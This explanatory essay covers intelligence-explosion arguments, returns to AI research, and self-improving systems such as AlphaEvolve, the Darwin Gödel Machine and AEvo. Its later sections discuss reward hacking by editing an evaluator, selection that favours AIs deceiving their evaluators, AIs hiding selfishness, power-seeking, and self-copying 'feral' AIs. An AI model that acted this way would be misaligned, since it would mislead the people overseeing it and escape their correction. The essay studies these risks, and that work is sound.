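rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In this equation, optimisation power means the design effort that people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It is an input, whereas Yudkowsky measures a result in bits. Recalcitrance is the amount of design effort needed to increase intelligence by one unit.

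Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. Let I start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 0.1 a year. The table shows later levels of intelligence under three assumptions about recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 3 |
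| Stays constant | dI/dt = 0.1 × I | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | dI/dt = 0.1 × I² | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, and the AI's intelligence grows by 0.1 a year. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence doubles about every 7 years. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, then intelligence after t years is 1/(1 − 0.1t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 10. Infinite intelligence is impossible, so the model must stop applying before then.

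Bostrom based the case of falling recalcitrance on the history of computing. He supposed that a roughly constant effort by human designers doubles an AI's capacity every 18 months. The same effort then brings ever larger gains, so recalcitrance must be falling as the inverse of capacity. He then added the AI's own effort. With time in months, this equation reproduces his results:

dI/dt = (ln 2 ÷ 18) × I × (1 + I)

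The 1 in the brackets represents the human designers and the I represents the AI, which starts out contributing as much as they do. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) reports that in this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to this part of his book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The 18-month example is therefore a moderate takeoff.

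### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky explains the threshold for an intelligence explosion using the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

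Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of growth depends on the length of each round as well as on k.

For a self-improving AI, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. If k is 0.5, one unit leads to another half unit, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds 2. If k is 0.9, the total approaches 10. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone adds over 100 units. Fifty rounds take half a century if each requires a new generation of chip factories, but seven weeks if the AI can rewrite its software in a day.

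Yudkowsky uses k to distinguish three scenarios:

1. k is below 1, and the intelligence explosion fizzles. This would happen if each equal gain in performance required exponentially more computing. For example, if 1,000 units of work brought a gain of log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 units, reinvesting that gain would raise the return only to 9.98.
2. k is slightly above 1, as in the world economy. Growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
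3. k is well above 1 over short periods, and a single AI improves enormously before anyone builds new hardware.

The comparison with uranium is only an illustration, and in one respect it makes AI look too easy to control. Unlike uranium, which does not push control rods back out, an AI pursuing a goal may look for ways round an obstacle.

### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument depends on an assumption that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21%. Chalmers accepts that the thesis could fail in this way,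 but his argument only requires it to hold for one kind of AI, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Faster computers could shorten the generations. Chalmers cites an argument in which computing speed doubles after every two years of research. If the researchers are AIs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the one after that six months. The total time approaches four years as the doublings continue, until physical limits stop them.

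Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He points out that Alan Turing's greater ability let him design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. Both objections are sound, so Chalmers's example cannot show that proportionate gains would continue through dozens of generations.

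### Returns to research

Economists have a version of the threshold that they can compare with data. They ask how many times the output of research doubles when the cumulative research input doubles. If this number is r, and C is the cumulative input relative to its starting level, then:

software efficiency = C^r

Suppose AIs have taken over all AI research and the supply of chips is fixed. Doubling software efficiency then lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates only if r is greater than 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes one year.

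| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% longer | About 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 3.4 years |

In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance falls as software improves if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is below 1. The earlier case in which ability was the square root of total effort has an r of 0.5.

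Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. It concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but notes that the data are limited and the models highly simplified.

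The uncertainty matters because the estimates of r are close to the threshold of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges extend below it, and the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Even an accurate figure for the past might not hold in future, since r could fall as researchers use up the easier improvements.

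### Do diminishing returns prevent an explosion?

Thorstad argues that good ideas probably become harder to find as research progresses. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but maintaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the beginning. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it.

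He is right that research becomes harder, but this doesn't necessarily keep r below 1. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, which implies an r of about 5. If better chips had increased research effort in proportion to their transistor counts, progress would have accelerated even though each researcher was becoming less productive.

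Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, the transistor figures imply that recalcitrance rose 18-fold as intelligence rose by 21.5 equal steps. If recalcitrance rises exponentially like this, growth in Bostrom's equation would eventually slow.

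However, a linear gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another. In the chess rating system, a 400-point lead gives expected odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead gives about a hundred to one. Chalmers recognises that rescaling a measure of intelligence, for example by taking logarithms, can make his argument fail. The relevant quantity is how much more AI research a better AI can do, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

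Thorstad also argues that claims of such extreme growth need correspondingly strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model of world population fitted past data with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The United Nations later expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This failure is a good reason not to take infinities in growth models literally. It is a weaker objection to a forecast of limited acceleration, such as ten doublings in a few years, though that forecast still needs evidence that r would stay above 1 throughout.

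### Experiments and hardware

Even very able AI researchers might have to wait for experiments. Thorstad gives the example of a process in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the rest not at all. The whole process can become at most ten times faster. New hardware also takes time, since people have to mine materials, generate energy and build factories.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far thinking can replace computing power in research. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits what the other can achieve.

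Suppose the computing power for experiments is fixed, researchers and computing power have equal weight, and the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is 2, effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no number of extra researchers can more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu show that if the inputs are substitutes, the condition for an explosion is still r greater than 1. If they are complements, an explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find so quickly that even a constant number of human researchers could cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

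To estimate σ, they looked at how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as relative prices changed. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The result depended on how they measured experiments:

| Measure of experiments | Estimate of σ | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power used for research | 2.58 | Strong substitutes |
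| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Strong complements |

The second estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in their theory, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first measure suits research in which small experiments are enough. The second suits research that must test ideas on models close to the largest in use, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow.

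When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold between substitutes and complements. This is an important exception to their description of the results as similar in every variation they tried.

The second estimate is less reliable than it looks, because nobody had figures for each company's research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the computing used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption made the number of large experiments a company could run constant, so once the calculation adjusts for training, the estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices. The study identifies which quantity matters, but it does not establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

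*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds three possible limits: shortages of human labour for tasks AIs cannot do, of computing power to run AI researchers, and of computing power to train new models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better AI helps research. Greater efficiency gets more research out of each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If all the tasks are needed, improving efficiency alone speeds up research less and less, because the tasks left to people delay the rest. This model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

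*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. In its assessment, productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the necessary threshold by September 2026, but newer systems were probably approaching it.

### Intelligence and its environment

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet rejected the premise, shared by all these models, that general intelligence can exist apart from a body, an environment and a culture. He argued that the human brain is specialised for human life, and doubted that one placed in an octopus's body would survive for long on the sea floor. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which Dembski had used against Darwinian evolution. He also argued that most of our problem-solving ability lies in civilisation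 rather than in individual brains, so improving one brain, or one AI, would not set off an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that the theorem averages over every possible world, most of them completely disordered, while real minds only need to work in this one. He called human brains general in the sense that they can learn far more kinds of task than chimpanzee brains can.

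This is a good answer to the argument from the theorem because the world has regularities that a search can use, which is also why the theorem does not refute natural selection. Chollet's point about civilisation is harder to dismiss, since an isolated genius without books or instruments would discover little. But an AI could use existing knowledge from the start, and many copies of it could work together. His argument is therefore more persuasive against a single AI advancing without outside help than against rapid progress by a large population of AIs.

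Chalmers shows that the argument for an explosion does not have to rely on general intelligence. It requires some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. If greater programming ability also brings greater ability in, for example, science, both can grow together. Abilities that do not increase with programming ability would not grow in this way, and an AI's abilities need not be related in the same way as a person's. The main question is then which abilities improve together, and this may differ between kinds of AI.

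### One system or a whole economy

Hanson doubts that one project could keep the gains from self-improvement to itself. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagines a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart's team, which aimed to use its tools to build better ones, demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never dominated any industry. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

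Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. A mouse may save a programmer time but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI's improvements could directly change the system that makes the next ones. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead. A large lead is more likely if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each success makes the next one easier. It is less likely if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they buy from one another. He attributed the relatively even spread of farming and industry mainly to information leaks. None of these conditions appears in the growth equations, so an r above 1 is compatible with either one dominant AI or rapid growth across many companies.

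Faster growth can still make a lead more important. If two companies each double their AI's ability every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If they double it every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Leaks would have to occur within weeks to prevent such a gap.

### The missing unit

None of these models measures intelligence in bits of optimisation power. Bostrom's equation leaves the unit of intelligence unspecified, k counts returns on an improvement, and the research models measure the efficiency of software. The unit matters because the same progress can be exponential in one unit and linear in another. Suppose an AI can hit a one-in-a-thousand target this year, a one-in-two-thousand target next year and a one-in-four-thousand target the year after. The rarity of its targets grows exponentially, but its optimisation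 power rises by one bit a year.

If intelligence goes to infinity at year 10 in Bostrom's equation, its logarithm does too, but far less dramatically. At year 9.99, intelligence is 1,000 times its starting level, which is only about 10 doublings, so a logarithmic scale that counts doublings has risen by about 10.

As a result, Yudkowsky's first claim, that one measure covers both evolution and minds, gives little support to his fourth, the forecast of an intelligence explosion. Even if biologists knew how many bits natural selection had accumulated per generation, they could not use that figure in any of these equations. Someone would first have to establish how many bits a given software improvement provides, and how much further research those bits make possible. The history of evolution can still suggest that feedback on the search process matters, but the forecast depends on measured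 returns to AI research.

### Speed, concentration and aims

The speed of growth affects how much time people would have to notice a dangerous system and respond. During a takeoff lasting decades, governments could pass laws and researchers could learn from the failures of weaker systems, whereas in one lasting days, people would have to rely on existing safeguards. How concentrated AI capabilities are affects who could respond. If many AIs have similar abilities, people may be able to use some of them to check the others, but a single system far ahead of the rest could be impossible to stop.

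Neither speed nor concentration determines an AI's goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately aims at. He also argues that resources and power help with a wide range of goals, so an AI might seek them whether it wanted to cure diseases or calculate digits of pi. Yudkowsky thinks a sudden takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals and on whether its programmers had managed to make them safe.

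Thorstad argues that without an intelligence explosion, the best-known argument for existential risk from AI loses its original support. He thinks the published estimates of this risk that he cites, including the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, lack a firm scientific basis to the extent that they depend on that argument. His criticism does not cover every way a catastrophe could happen. For example, companies and governments could gradually hand control to AIs over decades of ordinary growth and find only later that the AIs' goals conflict with their own.

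## AI systems that improve AI systems

AI systems already do some of the work of improving AI. How far each gain helps to produce the next depends on what the system is able to change. There are four degrees of feedback:

1. AI improves a product that plays no part in AI development, such as a drug or a timetable.
2. AI improves the tools that people use to build AI, such as chips and the software that runs on them.
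3. AI improves the code around a fixed model, for example the instructions and tools that a language model works with.
4. AI improves the training of its successor, so that the next model itself differs from the last.

An AI that designs a better drug does not become better at designing drugs. Designing better chips can improve AI indirectly, because the same budget can then train a larger model. Better code around a model can immediately make the whole system a better programmer, but the model still limits what the system can do. Only better training removes that limit, and it comes closest to the self-improving AI that Yudkowsky forecast.

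### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. A user supplies a complete but possibly crude program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that scores any version of the program.
2. The system picks one stored program to modify and several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt for a language model, together with their scores.
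3. The language model proposes changes, usually by quoting a stretch of code and giving its replacement.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, and the system stores promising results for use in later prompts.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this cumulative search to natural selection, with the language model supplying variation and the evaluator acting as the fitness function.

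The changes a language model makes are very different from copying errors. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the program to be improved trains an image classifier. The language model reasons that the network is too small and may overfit, which means learning its training images too closely to cope with new ones. It then adds three blocks of layers and replaces the training algorithm with a variant that discourages overfitting. Random changes to the program's text would almost never produce these edits. Even at the right place in the code, ten random characters from a standard keyboard would match a particular string only about once in 6 × 10¹⁹ tries, a rarity of 66 bits.

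An edit that blind mutation would rarely produce might be quite common among a language model's proposals, because the model was trained on code and explanations that people wrote. AlphaEvolve therefore starts with much of what people have learned about programming. It still has to test its proposals, since many plausible ideas fail, but it wastes far fewer trials than blind mutation would.

Researchers were using language models in place of random mutation before AlphaEvolve. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits an earlier method, Evolution through Large Models, with using them as "intelligent mutation operators". AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals to improve a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can improve hundreds of lines with thousands of proposals. AlphaEvolve also has richer prompts and more time for each evaluation, so the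 comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in proposals comes from better language models. But FunSearch did not benefit from larger language models, whereas AlphaEvolve performs better as its language model improves. Without that improvement, AlphaEvolve could not become more capable by helping to improve the language model it uses.

People still have to specify what counts as better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals, because early results exposed constraints they had not thought to state. The evaluator supplies the preference ordering, and writing a good evaluator can be a large part of the research.

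### What AlphaEvolve improved

Most of AlphaEvolve's published discoveries are products in the sense used here. Novikov and colleagues tried it on over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and found a better one in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement in this setting for 56 years.

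Google also used AlphaEvolve on the tools with which it builds AI. The results are the company's own figures:

- Google Cloud reports that a better way of scheduling tasks in data centres recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average.
- Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a small program that performs a basic calculation, 23% faster. This reduced the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.
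- The same announcement reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use.

AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so the first kernel helped to train the kind of model that had improved it. This feedback is weak. The 23% speed-up saved only 1% of training time, so the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of that time, and even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. For the process to sustain itself, a 1% saving would have to improve AlphaEvolve enough to find at least another 1%, and the published figures do not measure whether it does.

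The saving in researchers' time may matter more. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But this is one of many tasks in AI research, and the saving speeds up research overall only to the extent that engineers were waiting for better kernels. Google DeepMind later wrote in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that algorithms from the system were running in critical parts of the company's infrastructure.

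The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The comparison is only approximate, because AlphaEvolve's scores came from publications rather than from running both systems under the same conditions. Still, the result suggests that one company would struggle to keep the advantages of this kind of search to itself.

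### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program the user gives it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change instead.

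The process starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines the records of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and keeps it in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

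High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, but each working agent made directly from a parent lowers that parent's chance of being chosen again. This steers the search towards good agents it has explored little. Any agent in the archive could still become a parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which has tasks in existing Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They also tested the best agents with other language models, and tested each agent on the benchmark it had not been developed on.

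| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model used in the search (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
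| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Polyglot scores rose by 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used in the search but by 16.5 on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Choosing the best of many candidates on a small test commonly overstates the gain because the winner is partly lucky, so the search's own scores need checking. The remaining gain is large, and the agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved on Polyglot itself.

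The results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. This newer model scored no better than the old one when both used the original code, but 9.5 points higher when both used the evolved code. The better code made use of the newer model's greater ability, so improvements in code and models can reinforce each other.

Many of the changes were ordinary improvements to tools. For example, the evolved agent could view part of a file instead of the whole, and replace a specific piece of text. It could also attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. Repeated attempts use more computing power, so part of the higher score does not reflect greater efficiency.

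Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler versions. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. This slowdown is the best evidence that the feedback worked, because in the full system the agents that wrote the changes had themselves improved. In the second, the system kept only the latest working agent, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full system could go back to earlier agents in its archive. Its best agent on SWE-bench descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents, much as the most closely studied Avida program went through harmful mutations on its way to evolving the function EQU.

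The experiment rests on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at improving itself. This is reasonable because changing its own code is a programming task, but fixing a known bug is different from deciding which feature to add. The Polyglot run tested the assumption less directly, because o3-mini did the benchmark tasks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes to the agent's code.

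A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run, and they say its fixed language model limits what it can achieve.

### Editing the search procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it chooses parents or what it keeps in its archive. Some of its successors work on these parts of the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive a clade (an ancestor and all its descendants) is. The search can therefore favour an agent with a modest score whose descendants do well. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a task instead of between rounds of testing.

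Other systems make the procedure for improvement editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* lists two of them, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents. A third, AEvo, appears in Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*. An ordinary evolutionary search applies a fixed procedure, Π, to the history of earlier attempts:

results of the next round = Π(history)

AEvo adds a second AI, the meta-agent, which reads a summary of the history and rewrites the procedure before the search continues:

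new Π = edit(old Π, meta-agent's action)

The meta-agent edits the search procedure but never proposes candidates itself. If the search keeps producing programs that don't run, for example, the meta-agent can add a check that filters them out. It can also change which earlier candidates become parents, or how long the search runs before the next edit.

Both AIs can submit candidates to the evaluator, but they can't read its code or write scores. This is to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, an AI that could edit its own evaluator could easily raise its score without improving.

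On two benchmarks, one for work at a computer terminal and one for abstract reasoning, AEvo beat the strongest of five other evolutionary methods, which included the Darwin Gödel Machine, by an average of 26% in relative terms. A gain of that size would raise a score of 40% to about 50%. AEvo also matched or beat competing methods on three open-ended problems with the same number of rounds. The total computing power may still have differed, because the meta-agent uses some too.

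Changing the search procedure improved what the search found, which is direct evidence for part of Yudkowsky's third claim. His forecast also requires each edit to make later edits more effective. The meta-agent in AEvo rewrites the procedure but not itself or its language model, so there is still a protected level, one step further up.

| System | What AI changes | What stays protected | Degree of feedback |
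|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve in mathematics | Programs that solve a given problem | Language model, evaluator, most of the search procedure | Product |
| AlphaEvolve at Google | Scheduling, kernels, chip circuits | The same | Tools for building AI |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools and working methods | Language model, benchmark, archive, choice of parents | Code around a fixed model |
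| AEvo | The search procedure, and through it the candidates | Language models, evaluator, records, meta-agent | Code around a fixed model |

The word "most" in "most of the search procedure" is there because AlphaEvolve has an option that lets the language model improve the instructions in its own prompts. None of the systems in the table trains its own successor. AlphaEvolve comes closest, but its faster kernel only speeds up Gemini's training and doesn't change what the model learns. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that agents could one day rewrite the scripts that train their models, but leaves this out because training a model takes so much computing power.

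### Selection among self-designing AIs

If AIs design their successors and people decide which of them to run, the result is a kind of evolution. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts the mathematics of natural selection to this case. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it, and later designs might never return to the original. Harris therefore replaces the usual fitness landscape with an infinite branching tree of programs, in which every step leads to new designs.

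Two quantities drive the model. Q(n, m) is the probability that program m designs program n. It depends only on how m works, so people don't control it. The fitness of m, f(m), is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. The amount of program n in the next generation is then:

amount of n = Σ Q(n, m) × f(m) × amount of m, summed over all programs m

A program's long-run success depends on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 2. After ten generations, A's line has grown threefold and B's 512-fold, so B's descendants make up over 99% of the total. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which here is 1 for A and 2 for B. The model predicts that selection will favour AIs whose descendants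 keep designing successful descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure of clades is meant to identify such lines in advance.

Average fitness need not rise. If each program designs only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall towards zero because people have nothing better to choose. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, say 1%, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which only makes more identical copies. Locked copies preserve every success, so a bad redesign cannot destroy it. In the long run almost all the programs in the model are locked copies, so self-redesign has nearly stopped.

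The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive serves a similar purpose by keeping old agents available, and the version without an archive shows what can go wrong. Unlike a locked copy, however, an archived agent can still design new successors.

Harris shows that selection can favour deception as well as capability. Suppose people allocate computing power partly by their own judgement, and an AI can win more of it either by being more capable or by misleading them. If the effects of capability and deception add up, and successors inherit the two traits independently, then under the same two conditions selection drives both to their maximum. No AI has to plan this, because designs that happen to mislead their evaluators get more computing power and so have more descendants.

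The result depends on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. If each unit gained by deception reduced capability by two units, selection would favour the least deceptive designs. The result therefore shows how selection could favour deception, but not how likely this is. Harris suggests basing the allocation on objective tests instead of human judgement. AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people.

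Even selecting for the right qualities might not be enough, because a high average quality would offer little protection if a single badly flawed program could cause a catastrophe.

Harris acknowledges that the model is extremely simplified. The AIs in it do not communicate, respond to people's behaviour or combine designs from different lines. AlphaEvolve can already combine designs from different lines, since its prompts include several earlier programs and a new program can draw on all of them.

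### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich ask whether natural selection is a good description of AI development. They are replying to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between AIs will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Since selection usually produces selfish organisms, Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AIs that seek power.

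Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs can meet the conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly does, because its agents differ, some have more descendants than others, and descendants inherit most of their parent's code. But Lewontin's conditions leave open where variation comes from and who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development is less Darwinian than the evolution of wild animals in three of them:

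- Designers can make large changes at once, instead of many small ones.
- Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent merge as well as branch.
- Intelligent agents with some foresight choose both the changes and the survivors.

They consider the last difference the most important, and compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Breeders have made many dogs obedient and gentle by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. This process meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as evolution in the wild does, but it has produced the opposite of selfishness. They define a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. A domesticated population isn't necessarily safe, since people also breed dogs to fight and could select AIs for use as weapons.

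Hendrycks could reply that competition will force companies to select for profit instead of safety. Boudry and Friederich answer that aircraft and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its developers understand its workings less well. For most of history, breeders did not understand genetics either, but they could still select for the traits they wanted. Their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

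An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception cannot explain how selection made it selfish. They also know of no compelling reason to expect deception to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

Harris's model may explain this. Breeders select for the traits they reward, which may not be the traits they want. If misleading answers earn higher ratings, selection can favour them even when no AI has selfish aims, and the designers may not notice because the answers mislead them too. A tendency to mislead evaluators is not a drive for power, so this does not establish Hendrycks's full conclusion, but it does show that human control over reproduction is not enough to prevent harmful selection.

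Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could make AIs selfish and dangerous if they began to copy themselves without human supervision and to compete for computing power and money. Such AIs would be like domestic animals that have gone feral. Self-improving AIs need not evolve this way, because they might plan their own development with more foresight than human breeders have. They would then guide selection by their own goals, so it would be neither blind nor under human control. AEvo is a small step towards this, since it already lets an AI edit the rules for choosing which candidates reproduce, while people still control the scores.
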